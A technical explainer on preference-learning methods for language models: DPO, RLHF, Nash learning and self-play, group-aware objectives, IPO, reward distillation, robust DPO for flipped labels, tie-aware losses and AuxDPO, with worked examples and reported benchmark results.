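The exponential case arises when annotators mostly compare responses that the policy can't use. Let b = 10, and let 99.9% of users have utilities of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The remaining 0.1% like only B. Nearly all comparisons involve C. Because of the users who like only B, B beats C in 0.10% of their comparisons, while A beats C in 0.06%, so B gets a higher score. If the reference model almost never writes C and the KL limit keeps it that way, the policy has to choose between A and B. It chooses B, even though B's average utility is about a hundredth of A's and users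 prefer A to B 73% of the time.

This extreme case depends on a mismatch between the compared responses and those the reference model generates. Sampling the pairs from the reference model removes the mismatch, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly DPO can do in that setting, and it has no proven bound as low as that of Nash learning.

### Losses that any single score shares

In this analysis, DPO and RLHF have the same distortion because they produce the same policy. SimPO, ORPO and HyPO are also limited to one score per response. Changing the loss or removing the reference model does not restore information lost by pooling annotators' preferences.

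A better representation of the responses does not solve this problem. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses that form a cycle, each beating the next two thirds of the time. If the model's features can't distinguish the first response from the third, it has to predict 50% for that pair. If they can distinguish all three, the model still can't fit the preferences, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. In both cases the best scores are equal and the loss is 0.057 nats above the minimum for each pair of different responses, so the extra detail only turns a representation error into an aggregation error.

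Dong and colleagues also prove that training the representation and the reward together isn't guaranteed to reach the best balance between the two errors. In a simulation, the total excess loss rose over ten rounds of fitting rewards and shifting the policy toward high-reward responses.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes earlier proofs that an optimally trained linear reward can rank response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A. If each response can instead be scored independently, and comparisons are evenly distributed, a response that everyone values more always gets the higher score.

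### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning replaces the score with a model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes two steps:

1. Fit this preference model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. Its predictions don't have to be differences of scores, so they can form a cycle.
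2. Find the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Two policies each write a response, and the one whose response the preference model favors wins. At the Nash equilibrium of this game, neither policy can gain by changing.

The game has the same rules for both policies, so the equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of the time on average against any other. In the symmetric cycle from the previous section, where each response beats the next 70% of the time, the equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time. DPO produces the same policy if the reference model already writes the three responses equally often. If the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, DPO leaves them unchanged, and a policy that always writes C wins 54% of comparisons against the DPO policy.

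The methods differ more when the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. The last column shows the optimal DPO policy with β = 0.1 and the same number of comparisons for each pair.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Nash policy | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 33% | 97% |
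| B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 17% | 2% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 2% |

DPO gives A the highest score because A has the best average record. The DPO policy loses 59% of comparisons with a policy that always writes C. Against the Nash policy, each response wins exactly half the time. For A, the calculation is 0.33 · 50% + 0.17 · 80% + 0.50 · 40% = 50%.

The Nash policy has to vary its answers because any single response would lose to another. A user still receives one response, and most people would prefer some alternative to it. Nash learning also can't resolve disagreements that cancel out when preferences are pooled. With the two opposite groups at the start of this section, the pooled preference rate is 50% for every comparison, so every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives one group's least favorite response.

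### Reaching the equilibrium by self-play

Real responses are too numerous for a table, so practical methods approach the equilibrium by letting the policy compete with itself. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, repeats four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t.
2. Compare them with the preference model, and estimate w(y), the rate at which response y beats the current policy.
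3. Train a new policy to raise the log-probability of responses that win more than half of the time and lower that of the others.
4. Make the new policy the current one and sample again.

The loss in the third step is

L = E[ ( log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ] − η · ( w(y) − ½ ) )² ]

where η sets the size of the update. Like QRPO, SPPO fits each response to a numerical target, and the ½ stands in for the prompt-only term log Z(x). The reference model is the current policy, so its log-probabilities can be cached for one round only.

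In the uneven cycle, when the policy starts with equal probabilities, A beats it 57% of the time, and B and C each beat it 47% of the time. An exact update with η = 5 raises A's probability to 45% and lowers B's and C's to 27% each. Against this new policy, C wins 49% of comparisons and B wins 42%, because C does well against A, which is now more common. The next update therefore favors C over B, while DPO's fixed scores never rank C above B.

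The policy can keep circling in this way. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that the basic convergence proof covers the average of all the policies, not the last one. Practical systems, however, normally keep a single checkpoint. Adding a KL penalty to the game makes it possible to prove that the last policy converges. Limited samples and imperfect preference models weaken both guarantees.

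Another obstacle is that a policy that samples only from itself may rarely produce the responses that would beat it (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, adds deliberate exploration and reports better results than the RLHF and Nash baselines they tested with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

### Results of Nash methods

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* cites an early summarization experiment by Munos, Valko and colleagues. In it, a model trained with Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons with the same model trained by RLHF.

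Tsai and colleagues tested Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a related method that Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote five responses per prompt and GPT-4o supplied a sixth. A judge rated all six from 0 to 6. The researchers paired responses rated at least 5 with ones usually at least two points lower, and added some pairs from earlier rounds. They then trained with the DPO loss at β = 0.1, using the policy from the start of each round as the reference model. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates against GPT-4o, in percent.

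| Starting model | Before training | DPO on existing responses | DNO, GPT-4o as rater | DNO, open model as rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7 | 37.0 | 45.3 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8 | 7.1 | 18.4 | 16.3 |

These gains are weak evidence about cycles because the judge gave each response one rating, and ratings can't form a cycle within a prompt. DNO added fresh samples, a strong teacher's answers and repeated rounds to ordinary DPO. With Llama, removing the teacher's answers, removing the earlier pairs or accepting only pairs that the teacher won lowered the result by 6 to 10 points.

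GPT-4o was also the judge and the opponent in the evaluation, which may have favored models trained on its answers and ratings. Each result comes from a single run. The Mistral model's average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters. SPPO scored 31.3% on Llama, slightly below the starting model, but Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates for it and draw no conclusion about the method.

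*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) used real pairwise judgments and left the model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote 64 responses, and a preference model compared every pair. A linear program then found the equilibrium mixture of the 64 responses, and the system drew its answer from that mixture. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared these answers with reference answers on 100 prompts per dataset.

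| Dataset | One response from the model | Equilibrium of 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% |

On summaries, the result was close to that of a DPO-trained version of the model. A version that used self-play updates instead of the linear program needed less computation and did almost as well. The gains can't be credited to the equilibrium alone, because the table compares a single response with one chosen from 64, and a single-score reward model would also benefit from that choice.

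### Keeping groups separate

When groups want different things, developers can learn a separate reward for each group instead of pooling their preferences, but they must then decide how the policy should use these rewards. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists, protects the worst-off group by maximizing the lowest expected reward among the groups.

In the example where the two groups score A, B and C as (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), the reference model's responses average 1.5 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. If the KL penalty is small, the max-min rule moves the policy toward B, or toward an equal mixture of A and C, until both groups average 1. No shared policy can give both groups more than 1. A policy that is given the user's group as input can write A for the first group and C for the second, which gives each group 2.

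Comparing rewards between groups requires a convention for where each group's scale starts, because adding 10 to all of one group's scores would make that group look well off without changing its predicted choices. One solution is to measure each group's reward relative to the reward it gets from the reference model's responses. Even then, a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger score differences, which may or may not mean that its members care more.

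When groups don't overlap, one can also train a DPO adapter for each on the same frozen model. Overlapping groups are harder because six yes-or-no attributes can create up to 64 combinations, each with little data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups with one comparison per user. Its algorithm maintains a distribution over responses for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the distributions for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the distributions and weights of all the user's groups.

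The researchers tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, who fell into six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. They derived the training comparisons from the ratings and measured distortion on people held out from training.

| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware Nash learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
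| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, ordinary Nash learning raised average satisfaction but left the worst-off group worse off than random choice did. Its guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so some groups can lose out. The results in the last column come from a study in which Claude Haiku 4.5, playing 16 personas, rated six fixed answers to one science question. Neither study trained a language model, so it is still unknown whether the advantage carries over to policies that write new text.

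This research often uses simulated annotators. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes a dataset of 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, who prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. The researchers know each rater's group because they assigned it. Real annotators may not fall into such clear groups and may belong to different groups for different prompts.

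### What the alternatives cost

When a single score per response would be adequate, a preference model needs more labels than the score does. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares the two in a setting where a true score exists. Estimating the score of one of K responses can use its comparisons with all K − 1 others, whereas an unrestricted preference model estimates each pair separately. The preference model's error bound is about √K times larger. With 16 responses, it is about 4 times larger, and matching the score's accuracy would take about 16 times as many labels. The larger errors also give the policy more to exploit. A neural preference model shares information between pairs, so the gap is probably smaller in practice.

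The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of responses, from 15 pairs for six responses to 2,016 for 64. Tsai and colleagues avoided comparing every pair by having the judge rate all six responses in one query. On UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts, their design takes about 320,000 sampled responses, 64,000 answers from the teacher and 64,000 rating queries. Comparing all pairs would take about 960,000 judgments. DPO on a fixed dataset requires no new responses or ratings during training.

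The method of Hosseini and colleagues avoids training but has to sample and compare responses for every prompt a user sends. It also depends heavily on the model already producing good responses. In their theory, poor coverage of good responses hurts more with general preferences than with a single score.

Group-aware methods require information about who belongs to which group. Brodkey and colleagues' method uses this information during training and again whenever the policy answers a user, which raises privacy questions if the groups reflect age or health. In their bound, halving a group's share of the population doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy, while adding more groups of the same size increases that number much less. Without labels, a developer has to infer groups from repeated choices by the same people, which is impossible if each person gives a single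 comparison.

### When a single score is enough

Many violations of the Bradley-Terry model have little practical effect. In the pooled example with scores of (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0), the best fit with one score per response is off by about four percentage points on each rate and adds only 0.0035 nats to the average loss. It also ranks the responses correctly, and nobody in the pool prefers a different order. On the Chatbot Arena votes in the previous section, one score per chatbot predicted new votes slightly better than a separate estimate for every pair.

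Dong and colleagues cite a proof that preferences become almost certain to contain a cycle as the number of annotators grows, but they also cite a proof that RLHF follows majority preferences when a single evaluator labels each pair. A cycle matters only if the policy is likely to generate the responses involved and the preferences between them are strong.

The case for a single score is strongest when one judge or a written rubric supplies all the labels, because there are then no groups to protect. It is weakest for questions of politics, religion, humor or style, where people may want opposite answers. A developer can find out by having several annotators from each relevant group label the same few hundred prompts, keeping their identities with the labels:

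- If the groups mostly prefer the same responses, pool the data and use DPO.
- If they prefer opposite responses and each group is consistent, train separate policies or choose an explicit rule for sharing one. Nash learning on pooled data will not settle the conflict.
- If strong cycles remain within a group after repeated labeling, compare a pairwise preference model with a single score on held-out pairs. A clear improvement would justify the cost of Nash learning.

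## Handling one-sided, tied and mistaken labels

DPO can misjudge how strongly annotators prefer a response, even when most agree that it is better. Most datasets contain one label per pair, and DPO fits that label as if 100% of annotators would have chosen the preferred response, even if only 60% would have. DPO also has no label for a tie, and it treats mistaken labels as correct. Several changes to the loss address these problems, but a change that helps with one can make another worse.

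### Why a one-sided label has no finite optimum

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a response that always beats another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100% win rate requires an infinite score difference, which remains infinite when divided by β. The optimal policy therefore gives the losing response zero probability however high β is, and the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference model.

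For a share p of annotators who prefer y₁ to y₂, the earlier formula for the optimal policy's lead becomes, in terms of odds,

π_opt(y₁|x) / π_opt(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · [ p/(1 − p) ]^(1/β)

The last factor is the change in the odds between the two responses:

| Annotators who prefer y₁ | Factor with β = 0.1 | Factor with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.25 |
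| 80% | About 1 million | 16 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

A factor of a million is a change of 13.9 in log-probability, which averages only about 0.03 per token over two responses of 250 tokens each. The problem is the last row, where β has no effect.

With one label per pair, the observed share is always 0% or 100%, so every pair falls into that row. Collecting more labels per pair helps only slowly. If the true preference is 80%, three labels still all agree 52% of the time.

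Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer one response in a pair and β = 0.1. Once the log-probability gap between the two responses has grown by 4.05, the policy predicts a preference of 60%. If the pair had many labels, their opposing gradients would now cancel out. With only one label, training keeps widening the gap, and the gradient factor is still 0.40, compared with 0.50 at the start. In 40% of such pairs, the single label favors the response that most annotators like less.

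*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to a whole dataset. If no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability freely, a policy reaches the lowest possible DPO loss by giving every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response any probability above zero. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on text outside the dataset, an extreme form of the falling probabilities that similar pairs cause. In this setting, β affects how fast training approaches such a policy but not where it ends up.

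### What softens the problem in practice

Real training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. With β = 0.1, the gradient factor falls to 0.10 at a gap of 22 and 0.01 at a gap of 46, and most runs make only a few passes over the data. Shared parameters also limit the gap, because similar pairs with opposite labels act partly like repeated labels for one comparison. But a model with billions of parameters can still memorize many individual labels.

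Azar and colleagues think RLHF has a further safeguard against one-sided labels. Its reward model would also have to give infinite scores to fit these labels perfectly, but regularization keeps the scores finite, and the policy learns from those. DPO lacks this safeguard because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

Early stopping can replace some of it, but choosing when to stop is difficult. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn against relying on the validation loss, which only loosely tracks the quality of the text the model generates. Comparing sampled responses from several checkpoints is safer.

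### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the preference rate. IPO maximizes the rate at which the policy's responses beat responses from a fixed source, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model, where τ plays the role of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(win rate/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The change stays finite because a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

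With Δ_c and Δ_r again for the two responses' changes in log-probability, the loss is

L = E[ ( Δ_c − Δ_r − 1/(2τ) )² ]

With τ = 0.1, the target for the gap is 5, so the odds change by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the gap grows to 15, IPO reduces it, whereas DPO would keep increasing it. When annotators compare a pair many times, the target falls to (2p − 1)/(2τ), where p is the share of labels that favor the preferred response. The odds then change by a factor of about 2.7 for a 60% preference and 20 for an 80% preference.

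DPO with β = 0.1 would produce the factor of 148 if 62% of annotators preferred the chosen response. IPO with τ = 0.1 therefore treats every label as a mild preference, which is right for some pairs but not others. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that using one target for all pairs amplifies the training signal where the responses are nearly equal and dampens it where one is clearly better.

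The study of preference rankings by Chen and colleagues shows that the fixed target can also be too small to correct the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 in log-probability. IPO with τ = 0.1 would stop when the policy still favored the rejected response by 15. For the policy to favor the chosen response instead, τ would have to be below 0.025.

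Additional evidence can weaken a preference that IPO learns. Suppose the labels show that A beats B and B beats C. With τ = 0.1, IPO's target gap for each labeled pair is 5, so the optimal gap between A and C is 10. Adding a label that A beats C reduces that gap to 6.7, because this pair now has a target of 5 too. Fisch and colleagues proved that this also happens for longer chains.

IPO leaves two other DPO problems unsolved. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO limits only the ratio between the two responses, not how far each moves from the reference model, so both can still lose probability. IPO also cannot represent a cycle of preferences because, although it does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, it still gives each response a single score, its win rate against a fixed source.

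### IPO compared with DPO

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems. In one, they used three responses, labeled each pair once with a consistent ranking, and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO ended up always choosing the top response, whatever the strength of the KL penalty (τ). IPO stayed near the reference model when τ was high.

IPO has shown less benefit in language models. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared carefully tuned methods, including IPO, and found that each did about as well as DPO or worse. *ConfPO* (2025) also lists IPO among the variants with no consistent advantage over DPO.

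The best evidence for a bounded target comes from the summarization experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier. The squared loss in that experiment is IPO with τ = β/2. It kept the gap small, whereas under DPO's loss the gap kept growing and the win rate eventually collapsed. IPO is therefore more useful for limiting the damage from training too long than for improving a short, well-tuned DPO run.

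### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model but avoid reinforcement learning. They train a reward model r on the preference data, score every response once, and then fit the policy to the score differences:

L = E[ ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β( Δ₁ − Δ₂ ) )² ]

If the reward model has learned from similar pairs that about 60% of annotators would prefer y₁, the score difference is 0.405. With β = 0.1, the target for the gap is 4.05, the same as if DPO had seen many labels for this pair. Each pair gets its own finite target, which IPO cannot provide. The method can also use unlabeled pairs, and the reward model can be larger than the policy. But an overconfident or biased reward model passes its errors on to the policy.

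To reduce that risk, the researchers also trained policies on several reward models at once. For each batch, the loss uses the reward model closest to the policy's implicit reward. An added KL term penalizes the policy for lowering the probability of responses to which the reference model assigns high probability.

The researchers tested the methods on Reddit summaries with a deliberate length bias. They relabeled all the pairs with a reward model and treated its preferences as correct. They then built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, and tried seven values of β for DPO and seven of τ for IPO. When the longer summary won half of the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and the version with several reward models generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single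 reward model did best.

The researchers knew about the length bias and trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different amounts of it, which helped the ensemble. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model brought no gain. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the differences were small. The ensemble method won 65.8% of comparisons with the supervised model, single-model distillation won 65.6% and DPO won 64.2%. In direct comparisons, single-model distillation and DPO each won 48.2%.

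Barla and colleagues use an ensemble without a reward model. They split the preference data into separate parts, train a DPO adapter on each, and favor responses that have a reasonable probability under every adapter. A single misleading label affects only one adapter, so the others can counteract it. They report consistent improvements over DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Generating responses takes more compute, because the system has to run every adapter and may reject many samples when the adapters favor different responses.

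### Correcting mistaken labels

An annotator who misreads the instructions may record the opposite of their real preference. Let ε be the probability of such a flip. If 80% of annotators prefer a response and ε = 0.1, the recorded share is 74%. Random flips therefore make preferences look weaker, but they do not reverse the majority if ε is below one half.

Let L(c, r) be the ordinary DPO loss and L(r, c) the loss with the labels swapped. Label smoothing, also known as conservative DPO, mixes the two:

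L_smooth = (1 − ε) · L(c, r) + ε · L(r, c)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss instead:

L_robust = [ (1 − ε) · L(c, r) − ε · L(r, c) ] / (1 − 2ε)

In the first section's example, the margin was 0.7, so L(c, r) is 0.403 and L(r, c) is 1.103. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss is 0.170 if the annotator recorded the label correctly and 1.337 if they flipped it. The average is 0.8 · 0.170 + 0.2 · 1.337 = 0.403, the same as the DPO loss for the correct label.

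Label smoothing also gives a single label a finite target, because its loss is lowest when the policy predicts a preference of 1 − ε. Robust DPO instead adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's gradient factor, raising it from 0.33 to 0.67 in the example, so a single label widens the gap without limit and faster than in DPO. Robust DPO therefore corrects for flipped labels but worsens DPO's overconfidence about mild preferences.

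Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews. GPT-2 Large generated four continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers kept pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained on 10,000 pairs. The table shows the average reward of the trained models' reviews.

| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
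|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flipped labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Label smoothing | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

IPO and label smoothing both scored below plain DPO. RLHF was no safer against flipped labels, since PPO with an ordinary reward model reached only 0.78. However, the experiment's design favors robust DPO. Every correct label reflected a clear difference in sentiment, so a strong preference for the better response was appropriate, and the researchers knew the flip rate because they had set it themselves.

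Real flip rates are hard to estimate from labels alone, because a strong preference with many flipped labels can look the same as a mild one. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate ε by cross-validation. *RE-PO* describes noise from inconsistent instructions, unequal expertise and even adversarial annotators, which a single flip rate can't capture. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes weighting pairs differently in training. One added parameter controls the weighting. Its default is 1.0, but it may need tuning for each dataset.

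Flipped labels remove information that correcting the loss cannot restore. In Chowdhury and colleagues' theory, robust DPO at a flip rate of ε needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

In Hugging Face's trainer, `loss_type="robust"` selects robust DPO, and `label_smoothing` sets the flip probability. The documentation does not mention `label_smoothing` for the default loss, so anyone who wants conservative DPO should check that setting it changes the loss.

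### Adding ties

DPO requires a preferred response in each pair, so developers usually discard pairs whose responses are similar in quality. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs with similar responses, and Qwen2, whose developers paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest.

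They tested two statistical models that give ties a probability of their own. The Rao-Kupper model assumes that annotators declare a tie when they perceive a difference smaller than some threshold α. With d for the difference between the implicit rewards,

P(win) = σ( d − α )

P(loss) = σ( −d − α )

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. The researchers set α to 1.10, so that two equally good responses tie half of the time. A margin of 0.7 then gives a 40% chance of a win, 46% of a tie and 14% of a loss. The loss for a pair marked as a tie is −log P(tie), which pulls the margin toward zero. The other model, by Davidson, works similarly but makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of winning and losing.

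For the translation experiments, the researchers generated 32 translations of each sentence with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they trained a DPO model and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO training, with the slightly better response labeled as chosen, lowered the quality of translations and summaries at nearly every KL divergence from the reference model. When the tied pairs were included using the tie-aware losses, quality was about the same as with DPO on clear pairs alone, and the KL divergence was smaller.

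The experiments also show DPO's overconfidence in a real language model. On new tied pairs, the model trained with DPO on clear pairs usually predicted a preference probability close to 0% or 100%. With β = 0.1, its margins had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. When Chen and colleagues classified pairs by their margins, the DPO model was correct on 87% of clear preferences but only 33% of ties. The Rao-Kupper version was correct on 75% of clear preferences and 72% of ties.

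### Which correction to use

A developer can find out which problem their data has by collecting about five new labels for each of a few hundred pairs and then having a careful reviewer check the pairs where the original label disagrees with the new majority.

| What the check shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Annotators often split | Use repeated labels, or label smoothing if there is only one label per pair |
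| Annotators nearly always agree, but some original labels are wrong | Correct or remove the wrong labels; otherwise use robust DPO with the measured flip rate |
| Margins keep growing while sampled responses get worse | Stop earlier, or switch to IPO |
| A known bias such as length affects the labels | Distill reward models trained on data with different amounts of the bias |
| Many pairs are ties | Discard them, or use a tie-aware loss if the policy must stay close to the reference model |

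Repeated labels work best when the loss uses the share of votes, which is equivalent to label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair. If four of five annotators chose a response, ε is 0.2. Five unanimous votes would make the target infinite again, but adding one imaginary vote for each side gives a share of 6/7, or 86%. When each pair has only one label, a reasonable ε is the average share of annotators in the minority.

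Labeling each pair more than once means covering fewer pairs, since a budget of 10,000 labels covers 10,000 pairs once or 2,000 pairs five times. Repeated labels are most worthwhile for unusual prompts, where the model can't learn the strength of a preference from similar pairs. For a large, varied dataset and a short training run, plain DPO is a sensible starting point, because neither label smoothing nor IPO has reliably beaten it.

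## When the model cannot represent the reward behind the preferences

DPO can go wrong even when every label is correct, the data is unlimited and the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. This is because a network with a fixed number of weights can produce only some distributions over responses, and therefore only some implicit rewards. The right scores exist in this case, unlike when no score can represent the preferences. A separate reward model might learn them, but no setting of the policy's weights expresses them.

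### DPO as a projection

Each setting of the policy's weights gives every response an implicit reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO with unlimited data picks, from the rewards the policy can express, the one that minimizes

Σ n(a, b) · KL( p(a, b) ‖ p̂(a, b) )

The sum runs over pairs of responses to the same prompt. Here n(a, b) is the number of times annotators compared a with b, p(a, b) is the share who prefer a, and p̂(a, b) is the share that the implicit reward predicts.

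If the policy can express the true reward, every term can reach zero, the counts don't matter, and DPO gives the same policy as RLHF. If it can't, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the counts determine which errors get the most weight. Pukdee and colleagues found the same weighting for data that violates the Bradley-Terry model, but here the data fits that model and the error arises because the policy can't express the true reward.

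### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues use an example with one prompt and three responses to show how badly this can turn out. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so B is best. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely and gives an average reward of 2.

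Relative to C, the policy's implicit rewards are βθ for A and −βθ for B, while the true rewards are 1 for A and 2 for B. Both A and B should become more likely relative to C, but any change in θ that makes one more likely makes the other less likely.

Suppose annotators nearly always compare A with C, and prefer A 73% of the time. DPO reproduces this rate by setting βθ to 1, so with β = 10, θ is 0.1.

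| Comparison | True rate | DPO's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 73% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 27% |
| B over A | 73% | 12% |

The probability of B, the best response, falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.968. More labels or a better optimizer would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum. The result is also worse than likelihood displacement, because B becomes less likely relative to A, which annotators like less.

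### Changing the comparison counts

The annotators' preferences stay the same in every row of this table. Only the pairs they compare change.

| Training | θ | Probability of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mostly A with C | 0.100 | 0.301 | 1.968 |
| DPO, mostly A with B | −0.050 | 0.350 | 2.017 |
| DPO, mostly B with C | −0.200 | 0.402 | 2.073 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 0.348 | 2.014 |
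| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 0.351 | 2.018 |

Even a moderate imbalance can make DPO move the policy in the wrong direction. If the other two pairs each make up half of the remaining comparisons, this happens once A against C makes up more than about 65% of the total. At that share, DPO leaves the policy unchanged.

Comparing mostly B with C gives the highest average reward, but DPO moves the policy too far from the reference model. The KL penalty of 0.13 exceeds the reward gain of 0.07, so the policy scores lower on the RLHF objective than the reference model does.

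RLHF avoids the dependence on counts if its reward model has learned the scores accurately, because its second stage averages those scores over the policy's own responses. For high β, Gopalan and colleagues derive an approximate solution:

θ_RLHF = θ_ref + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · g

Here g is the gradient of the average reward at the reference model, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the weights changes the policy's distribution. In the example, g is (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3 and F is 2/3. With β = 10, this gives θ = −0.05 and an average reward of 2.017, close to the exact values in the table. A policy that could represent any distribution would reach 2.067, so with one parameter RLHF misses most of the possible gain but still improves on the reference model.

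A developer can choose which pairs to label, but the best choice depends on a reward that nobody knows beforehand. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this choice as an experimental design problem, where the goal is to improve the trained policy's performance within a fixed labeling budget.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives each response in the dataset an adjustable offset δ, which the loss adds to the implicit reward. The offsets serve only during training. For each pair, the loss is

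−log σ( r̂_c − r̂_r + δ_c − δ_r )

with r̂ again for the implicit reward.

Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels by themselves and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not change the RLHF solution if added to the true reward. For such offsets, the average of δ(y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) over the reference model's responses is zero. In practice, a penalty pushes this average toward zero on the training data.

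In the example, the rule requires A and B to have the same offset and leaves C's free. AuxDPO can then fit all three preference rates with θ = −0.05 and offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The implicit rewards are about −0.5, 0.5 and 0, and adding the offsets gives the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The counts no longer affect the answer, as long as the comparisons link A and B directly or through C.

The method needs more resources than DPO because it uses the reference model's gradient for every response, which the two cached log-probabilities per pair do not provide. Storing these gradients for 60,000 pairs and an adapter of 80 million parameters would take about 19 TB in 16-bit precision. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues compute the gradients one batch at a time and apply the penalty within each batch.

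The experiments compared AuxDPO with DPO on two Llama models and one Qwen model, with all weights trainable. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to each starting model on RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the chosen response the higher log-probability.

| Model | DPO, trained on RewardBench 2 | AuxDPO, trained on RewardBench 2 | DPO, trained on UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, trained on UltraFeedback |
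|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

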